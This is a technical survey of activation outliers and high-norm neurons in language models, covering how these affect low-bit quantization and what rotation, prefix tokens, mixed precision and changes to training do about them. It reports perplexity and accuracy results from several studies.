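With 4-bit activations, one scale per token is no longer enough. In *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU*, Liu (2026) trained a gated model with 300 million parameters and quantized its weights and activations to 4 bits, using one scale per token for activations and one per group of 128 weights. Perplexity rose from 23.6 to 1,727. Quantizing only the weights to 4 bits did almost no damage.

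Liu then kept some of the layers in 16 bits:

| Layers kept in 16 bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 1,727 |
| Attention output | 1,623 |
| Down projection | 719 |
| Query, key and value | 323 |
| Gate and up projections | 141 |
| Query, key, value, gate and up | 31.3 |

In this model, most of the damage occurs in the layers that take the residual stream as input, whereas in the 8-bit experiments it came from the spikes. The type of scale can explain the difference, because per-token scales stop a first-token spike from harming other tokens but don't protect against residual dimensions that are large on many tokens.

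Outliers are still hardest to remove from the down projection's input. Liu's training method, Depth Registers, reserves 64 of the 1,024 residual dimensions and penalizes values above 3 in them. This reduced 4-bit perplexity to 119 without making the 16-bit model worse. Excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy-tailed values are, fell from 35.9 to 2.85 for the attention inputs, but only from 1,921 to 1,860 for the down projection's input. Limiting the residual stream limits a neuron's gate and up responses separately, but the neuron multiplies the two, and one unusually large response is enough to produce an outlier. These results come from one training run per setting.

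Larger models show the same pattern, and the first token isn't the only cause. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) excluded the first-token sink from their statistics and still found average crest factors of 27 to 47 at the down projection's input. At 4 bits, 93–98% of the values there would round to zero. They did not identify the neurons responsible or measure their norms, so high-norm neurons may have little to do with these outliers.

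### Rescaling

Current remedies change the down projection's input, protect that input, or keep its spikes out of the text. SmoothQuant, a widely used method, divides each activation channel by a constant and multiplies the matching weights by the same constant. For the down projection, this uses the rescaling symmetry between a neuron's up row and its down column.

Rescaling divides a neuron's activations by the same constant on every token, so it works poorly when the activation spikes on only one. Suppose a neuron's activation is 500 on the first token and 0.5 on the others. Dividing by 100 gives 5 and 0.005, so the ordinary activations may round to zero, and the neuron's column in the down projection becomes 100 times longer. SmoothQuant also normally stores its constants in the preceding normalization layer, but no such layer comes directly before the down projection.

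The following results from Yang and colleagues are perplexities on WikiText-2. The models use 8-bit weights and activations, with one activation scale for all tokens.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit model | 5.27 | 4.79 | 3.22 |
| Plain 8-bit | 8.63 | 34.09 | 8.06 |
| SmoothQuant | 9.91 | 34.87 | 8.80 |
| Prefix tokens | 5.76 | 6.00 | 6.01 |
| Inputs of the worst layers in 16 bits | 5.76 | 5.24 | 3.83 |
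| Prefix and 16-bit inputs | 5.57 | 5.13 | 3.71 |

SmoothQuant made all three models slightly worse. After Yang and colleagues kept the inputs with the worst spikes in 16 bits, adding SmoothQuant helped a little, giving 5.53, 5.12 and 3.60.

### Prefix tokens and mixed precision

Adding a prefix makes the spikes happen before the user's text begins. For Llama-2-7B, Yang and colleagues used a three-token prefix consisting of the start-of-text marker, "all" and a period. They ran it through the unquantized model once and stored the resulting keys and values, which later tokens can attend to. Because only the first suitable token triggers a spike, the user's text then produces few or none.

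Other groups developed the same idea. *Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization* (2024) searches for suitable prefix tokens one at a time, then tunes the prefix by training. This method raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy more than 30 percentage points above that of the best earlier method in 8-bit quantization with a single activation scale fixed in advance. *PrefixQuant* (2024) also isolates outlier tokens in a prefix, and reports that initial tokens are always outliers, whatever their content.

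These results support the view that early-layer super neurons supply a fixed signal. The stored keys and values are the same for every text, so the model evidently doesn't need to compute a new spike from the user's first token.

Mixed precision is a simpler fix. In Llama-2-13B, Yang and colleagues kept the inputs of only 6 of 160 linear layers in 16 bits, which removed nearly all the damage from quantization. Those layers run more slowly because they can't use fast 8-bit multiplication.

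### Rotation

Rotation spreads a large value over many coordinates. Multiply the neuron activations a by an orthogonal matrix R, and multiply the down projection D by the transpose of R:

(D Rᵀ)(R a) = D a

Rotation leaves the output unchanged before rounding but makes the activations easier to round. For example, rounding (8, 0.5, 0.3, −0.4) to 4 bits uses a step of 1.14 and gives (8, 0, 0, 0). A Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1 before scaling, can rotate the vector to (4.2, 4.1, 4.3, 3.4), which reduces the step to 0.61. Rounding and rotating back then gives about (8.29, 0.31, 0.31, −0.31). The small values are no longer rounded to zero, and the squared error is about a quarter of what it was without rotation.

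Rotation works well on real models. In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's measurements, a full rotation reduced the down projection's crest factor to between 3.65 and 3.88 in every model that received one. Only 19–22% of the values then rounded to zero, a share similar to that of the bell curve in the worked example. With 4-bit activations, rotation lowered Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity from 142 to 8.42, compared with 7.46 for the unquantized model.

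The rotation has to cover the whole vector to work this well. A common implementation can't build a Hadamard matrix for the 9,728 neurons in each Qwen3-4B layer, so one workaround is to rotate 19 separate blocks of 512. An outlier then shrinks by a factor of about 23 (√512) instead of about 99 (√9,728). With these blocks, the crest factor stayed at 7.0, and quantizing this one type of input raised perplexity from 7.35 to 10.3. A full-width matrix lowered the crest factor to 3.85. With all inputs quantized, it reduced the loss of accuracy on TriviaQA from 11.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

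Rotation also takes more computation at the down projection. Software can merge a rotation of the residual stream into the weights in advance, but not a rotation of the neuron activations, because multiplying the gate and up responses entry by entry doesn't commute with a rotation. The model therefore has to rotate the activations each time it runs. *APEX4* (2026) avoids this extra computation by leaving them unrotated. It combines rotations elsewhere with scales for groups of different sizes and some training to imitate the original model.

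Rotation can be unnecessary when fewer values share each scale. *ReQAT* (2026), which trains models in 4-bit formats, found that leaving the down projection unquantized substantially reduced the training loss in the MXFP4 format. Quantizing that layer with blockwise rotation gave almost the same loss curve as leaving it unquantized. The method uses no rotation for NVFP4, a format in which only 16 values share a scale.

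Rotation may not solve the problem completely. In Liu's small model, it reduced 4-bit perplexity from 1,727 to between 25.5 and 26.0, still 8–10% above the original 23.6. Liu considers the remaining gap consistent with heavy tails at the down projection that rotation can't remove. But Sathyanarayanan and Xu saw perplexity rise by 6–16% in models whose inputs looked like a bell curve after rotation, so ordinary 4-bit rounding could account for the gap in Liu's model.

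### Would deleting the neurons help?

No published study appears to delete neurons with high weight norms and then measure quantization error. Raman and colleagues come closest, setting the spike to zero at the neuron, before the down projection. They note that this should make the activations easier to quantize. In their Llama-3.2-3B example, the largest remaining value is 37.09, which reduces the 8-bit quantization step from 3.93 to 0.29. But they report perplexity only for unquantized models, so the benefit to quantized models remains untested.

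A small quantization error after deleting neurons wouldn't prove that the deletion was a good idea, because quantization error compares a model with its own unquantized version, and the deletion changes that version. A model whose weights are all zero, for example, has no quantization error. *House of Cards* reports that removing five early-layer neurons raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity from 5.75 to 104.57. If quantization then raised it to 105, the quantization error would be tiny even though the deletion had already broken the model.

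A fair test of deleting high-norm neurons would measure the original model and a copy without those neurons, each before and after quantization. It would compare both quantized models with the original unquantized one, and include a control that deletes the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Deletion would also have to do better than keeping the high-norm neurons in 16 bits. One neuron in Llama-2-7B has 12,288 weights, about 0.0002% of the model, so storing it in 16 bits adds almost no memory, though handling its activation separately may slow the computation.

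Perplexity should not be the only measure in such a test. With tuned 4-bit activations, Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that perplexity rose by 6–16% while accuracy on factual questions fell by 10–23%, and rarely known facts were the most likely to be lost. They also replaced the rounding error in Llama-3.2-3B with random noise of the same overall size. Perplexity was almost the same (8.94 with noise and 8.84 with real rounding), but with noise the model failed 506 of the 777 questions it had originally answered correctly, compared with 227 under real rounding.

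## Can a model be trained or repaired to work without them?

Researchers have trained models that have far smaller extreme activations than ordinary models and predict text about as well or better. Removing extreme activations from some finished models severely damages their performance, so the activations seem to do necessary work that a model can be trained to do another way. The evidence about high-norm neurons is weaker, because none of the training experiments report neurons' weight norms in the altered models.

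A part is redundant if a finished model works equally well without it. It is replaceable if deleting it does harm, but a model trained or retrained without it works equally well. It is necessary if no training method can make up for its absence, which is hard to prove because someone may find a better method. Setting Llama-2-7B's massive activations to zero made its perplexity infinite, so they aren't redundant in that model. But its later layers had adapted to those values throughout training, and a model trained without them might work well.

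Entropy neurons seem to be largely replaceable in GPT-2. Baroni and colleagues disabled the mechanism these neurons work through and fine-tuned the models, which then predicted text almost as well as before. The other training experiments concern the kind of large activations that early-layer neurons produce.

### Outliers as a by-product

Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, argue that extreme activations are a mechanical side effect of how training arranges the weights. When they fed random noise into a trained Qwen2.5-0.5B model, extreme values still appeared. An untrained copy, given real data, produced nothing above 10. The trained weights therefore produce these values regardless of the input's content. The values could still be useful, because a neuron that supplies a fixed signal on the first token should also do so when the input is noise.

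They also traced one extreme value to the weights. In an ungated layer, if one ignores the activation function, the output on residual dimension k is

y_k = Σ sᵢ (w · uᵢ)(vᵢ · x)

Here w is the row of the output matrix that writes to dimension k. Each sᵢ is a singular value of the input matrix, and uᵢ and vᵢ are the matching output and input directions, each of length 1. The output becomes extreme when w lines up with one of the uᵢ and the input x lines up with the matching vᵢ. In the image model ViT-B, the first term alone gives 18.189 × (−9.1847) × (−5.6165) ≈ 938. Including the activation function gives 884, close to the actual value of 880.

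The vector w belongs to a residual dimension, not to a neuron. Its length must be at least 9.18, but the direction u₁ could lie mostly on one neuron whose input row has a large norm, or be spread over hundreds of ordinary neurons. The calculation also doesn't explain why training aligned the weights.

Liang and colleagues' remedy is an extra loss term that penalizes large values in the residual stream after every block:

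0.01 × average of (|value| / 3)⁴

Before averaging, a value of 3 contributes 1 and a value of 30 contributes 10,000. Suppose a model has 12 blocks and 768 residual dimensions, and one token in a 1,024-token text has a single value of 1,000 after one block. That value alone adds about 13 to the loss. For comparison, a model with a perplexity of 20 has a prediction loss of about 3.

They trained models of the GPT-2 design from scratch with and without the penalty:

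| Parameters | Largest activation, without → with penalty | 16-bit perplexity, without → with penalty | 8-bit perplexity with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 823 → 17 | 20.04 → 18.68 | 19.26 |
| 350 million | 24,563 → 19 | 16.77 → 15.18 | 15.64 |
| 774 million | 32,361 → 18 | 14.78 → 13.79 | 13.89 |
| 1.6 billion | 32,889 → 19 | 13.84 → 12.39 | 12.58 |

Without the penalty, 8-bit training collapsed at every size. The 16-bit runs at 350 and 774 million parameters apparently collapsed too, so their figures come from the best checkpoint before the collapse. The paper's text and results table also disagree about some 8-bit perplexities. Even so, the penalty clearly did not make these models worse. It also made them easier to quantize after training. When each tensor was quantized to 8 bits with a single scale, perplexity in the 350-million-parameter model rose from 15.18 to 16.50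 with the penalty and from 16.77 to 1,491 without it.

These results show that extreme values are replaceable in the GPT-2 design, but that design may be an easy case, since perplexity barely changed when Owen and colleagues set GPT-2's massive activations to zero. The penalty also limits only the size of a value, and the next normalization removes most of that size anyway. If one coordinate is 20 and the other 767 are about 0.2, the large one still dominates the vector. A first-token neuron could therefore keep supplying its signal at a much smaller scale.

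### Outliers as a way to rescale

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that models use large outlier values throughout the network to shrink the other coordinates at the next normalization, as entropy neurons do before the final prediction.

Their main evidence from finished models concerns dimensions that are large on most tokens, which they call residual sinks. In one of their models, dimension 304 was consistently large, but its learned normalization gain fell as low as 0.004, compared with about 1 for most dimensions. The large value therefore shrinks the others during normalization but contributes almost nothing itself. If it accounts for 90% of the vector's length, the other coordinates have 44% of the length after normalization that they would have had without it, and if it accounts for 99%, they have 14%.

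Qiu and colleagues then trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens and restricted the outliers in various ways:

| Change to the model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Activations capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Activations capped at 100 or 10 | – | training diverged |
| Sigmoid instead of SiLU in the feed-forward gate | 1,300 | 1.975 |
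| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Gated attention, capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| Gated attention, GatedNorm and sigmoid | 280 | 1.948 |

Gated attention scales attention outputs directly, using learned gates that depend on the input. GatedNorm does the same for each coordinate after a normalization layer. With gated attention, even capping activations at 10 did little harm, so the model seems to need some way to rescale its signals but doesn't need extreme activations to do it.

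Many of the differences in loss are only a few thousandths. In the much smaller models that Li and colleagues trained, validation loss varied by about 0.01 between random seeds, so some of these gaps could be noise. The divergence under a cap of 100 is much less likely to be noise.

The sigmoid runs come closest to testing the neurons themselves. A sigmoid gate never exceeds 1, so a neuron's activation can grow only in proportion to its input, whereas under SiLU it can grow with the square. Replacing SiLU with sigmoid raised the loss by 0.011 in the ordinary model but slightly lowered it in the model with gated attention and GatedNorm. Neurons that can produce extreme outputs therefore seem to help mainly when the model has no other way to rescale.

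GatedNorm also helped larger models. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24 billion parameters that already had gated attention, it raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8, and from 50.9 to 53.4 after 4-bit quantization.

Released models also provide evidence that useful language models can work without first-token massive activations. Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, and its largest residual value in Qiu and colleagues' sample was only 38.5. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has learned parameters that absorb spare attention, and its real tokens showed neither attention sinks nor massive activations. Both models still had residual sinks, and such models may still contain neurons with unusually long weight vectors.

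### Why a penalty works where a cap fails

TWEO kept activations below about 20 without gated attention, whereas Qiu and colleagues' training diverged when they capped activations at 100. A standard cap passes no gradient once a value exceeds it, so the model gets no direct signal to reduce that value. TWEO's penalty instead pushes large values down while still letting the prediction loss adjust them.

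TWEO's language models also have ungated feed-forward layers, while Qiu and colleagues' have gated ones. Qiu and colleagues report their capped runs at only one learning rate, 0.0043, so a lower rate might have prevented the divergence. Running both methods on the same model would show which difference matters.

Qiu and colleagues leave open why training needs rescaling. One possible reason is that a large residual vector at the first token keeps that token's gradient small during the backward pass, when training computes how to change each weight. The first token receives gradients from all the later tokens that attend to it, and normalization divides their total by the size of the residual vector. If the vector's root mean square falls from 60 to 6, the gradient becomes about ten times larger.

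McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tested this relationship by removing large residual dimensions one at a time. The gradient multiplied by the root mean square stayed nearly constant, as the explanation predicts. They also cite an experiment in which weakening the gradients that pass through attention's value vectors suppressed massive activations but left the attention sinks in place. If this explanation is right, a model may need large values to keep training stable even if it could work without them afterwards, though TWEO's stable runs suggest that training doesn't always need them.

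### Changing what the neurons receive

Li and colleagues tried to prevent sinks by changing the attention outputs that trigger super neurons. They trained three versions of a 152-million-parameter model, one with ordinary attention, one with sigmoid attention and one with head-wise normalization.

Sigmoid attention drops the rule that attention weights must add up to one. Each weight is a separate number between 0 and 1, so a head can ignore every token without a sink. This suppressed the sinks, but the model learned more slowly and had a higher validation loss than the ordinary model.

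Head-wise normalization keeps softmax and rescales each head's output:

ô = λ ⊙ o / RMS(o)

Here o is the head's output for one token and λ is a learned scale that all heads share. The outputs then have a similar size at every position. Averaged over four random seeds, the results were:

| | Ordinary attention | Head-wise normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 2.781 | 2.742 |
| Dimension disparity | 82.7 | 33.7 |

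Dimension disparity is the first token's largest value divided by its average magnitude, averaged over layers. The drop in loss corresponds to perplexity falling from 16.1 to 15.5 and is several times the variation between seeds.

Both changes suppressed sinks, but one made predictions worse and the other made them better, so removing sinks doesn't determine the loss by itself. Head-wise normalization also balances the heads against one another, which could explain some of its benefit. The first token's vector remained more uneven than a random bell-curve vector with 768 coordinates, which would have a disparity of only about 4.

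Li and colleagues found that in models with gated attention, the gates open wider at later positions, so the first token's output shrinks the most. This could remove the input that activates a first-token neuron. They plotted gate and up norms for Llama-2-7B but report only activations and losses for the three versions of their 152-million-parameter model. Plotting the same norms for those versions would show whether super neurons still form when attention sinks don't.

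### Earlier changes to the block and the optimizer

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to reduce outliers. The first is an "outlier-protected" block that removes the usual normalization layers. To keep training stable, the block scales down what each layer adds to the residual stream and limits the attention scores, usually by normalizing queries and keys.

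At 1.2 billion parameters, this block and a standard one both reached a perplexity of 13.9. In a short run at 7 billion parameters, the model with this block matched the standard model's loss, and its peak kurtosis stayed below 10, while the standard model's exceeded 600. Kurtosis here ranges from 1, when all residual dimensions are equally active, to the number of dimensions, when only one is active.

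Qiu and colleagues found that removing normalization is harmful. When they replaced it with a function that acts on each coordinate separately, the loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216. The outlier-protected block complicates this finding by showing that a model can do without the usual normalization layers if other changes make up for them.

He and colleagues' other remedy was SOAP, an optimizer that applies AdamW in a rotated coordinate system. AdamW's separate step size for each weight seems to encourage large values on individual dimensions. These are perplexities for models with 125 million parameters, before and after 8-bit quantization:

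| Block and optimizer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, AdamW | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard, SOAP | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Outlier-protected, AdamW | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier-protected, SOAP | 14.71 | 14.87 |

Changing the optimizer may reduce outliers at larger scales too. McClendon and colleagues cite a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens with an optimizer other than Adam. The model did not develop the usual outliers.

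Low kurtosis doesn't rule out high-norm neurons, because a neuron's down-projection column can have a large norm without any single entry being unusually large. SOAP could therefore spread a neuron's output over many dimensions without reducing that norm.

### Does training rebuild an outlier?

When McClendon and colleagues removed the largest activation from a 51-million-parameter model and continued training, it grew back. Their later comparisons suggested that training regulates the overall size of the first token's vector, so the recovery doesn't seem specific to that dimension. In three copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds, the three largest dimensions had no overlap, so no particular dimension is essential, even though training repeatedly produces similar large activations.

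Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, argues that such regrowth shows the outliers have a function. Vemula split the residual stream into a working stream and a protected stream, and the model made its predictions from the protected one. If outliers exist only because one stream has to serve for both working and prediction, the protected stream should not need them. In a 290-million-parameter model, it still developed an outlier, 3.4 times as large on the first token as on the average token.

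This result is less surprising because the protected stream receives the working stream's contents through a learned map that starts as an exact copy. The outlier was on the same dimension in both streams. The ordinary model's main outlier was no larger on the first token than elsewhere, so the split model didn't simply rebuild it. Normalizing queries and keys also reduced the outliers to a similar size with about the same perplexity, which suggests that models of this size don't need large outliers.

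### Repairing a model after deletion

An informal experiment described in a forum post tested whether a trained model can recover from losing a super weight. The experimenter deleted a single down-projection weight in OLMo-1B, from neuron 1710 to residual dimension 1764. Perplexity on a sample of WikiText-2 rose from 17.4 to 2,884.

The experimenter then froze the model and trained a single vector added to row 1764 of the same matrix, the row for that residual dimension. The training objective was to match the original model's predictions. After 400 small training steps on a laptop, perplexity was 25.2. This reversed about 93% of the increase in loss, though perplexity was still 45% above the original.

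The patch had a cosine of only 0.13 with the original row and was almost three times as long (3.01 compared with 1.14), so it didn't simply restore the missing weight. Keeping only its 16 largest entries made the repair much worse, so the repair apparently relied on many neurons. The super weight's function therefore seems mostly replaceable in this model. Repairing a different row would show whether residual dimension 1764 itself is hard to replace.

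The repair also worked much better than restoring the massive activation in Llama-7B, which reversed only about 10% of the increase in loss. The patch acts on every token, so it could also replace whatever the super weight did on ordinary tokens. But the two experiments used different models, and the repair was run only once.

### Training only the largest weights

If a few weights matter so much, training only those weights might seem an efficient way to adapt a model. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, found that it destroys the model's ability to do the task. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions:

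| What they trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.65% |
| 100 super weights | 25.30% |
| 4,096 super weights | 26.30% |
| 4,096 super weights and their neighbours in the matrix | 25.59% |
| 4,096 random weights in the down projections | 64.18% |
| A low-rank update to the down projections | 68.77% |

A low-rank update changes a whole matrix through two much smaller ones. The two controls suggest that neither the down projections nor the small number of trained weights caused the failure. Both controls used a single random seed.

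It is unclear which weights the researchers trained. The methods section describes a ranking by size, while the limitations section says the experiments used the super weights Yu and colleagues found from activation spikes. OLMo-1B has only two of those super weights, so most of the 4,096 trained weights must have come from elsewhere, presumably the ranking by size. The result is therefore mainly about large weights and doesn't single out high-norm neurons.

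The failure doesn't show that a model has to keep these weights. Training changed them by 8.2% on average, which suggests that the model is sensitive to their exact values when the rest of it stays fixed. The fine-tuning runs also used only one learning rate, and a lower one might have avoided the collapse. The repair patch, which had more adjustable weights (8,192) than most of these runs, worked, but it adjusted a complete row and learned from the original model's predictions.

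Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed the two largest down-projection entries in each of five other models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Perplexity and accuracy barely changed, so those entries were redundant, at least when the rest of the model was intact. This was true even of the Qwen model, whose largest weights were bigger than those in OLMo-1B.
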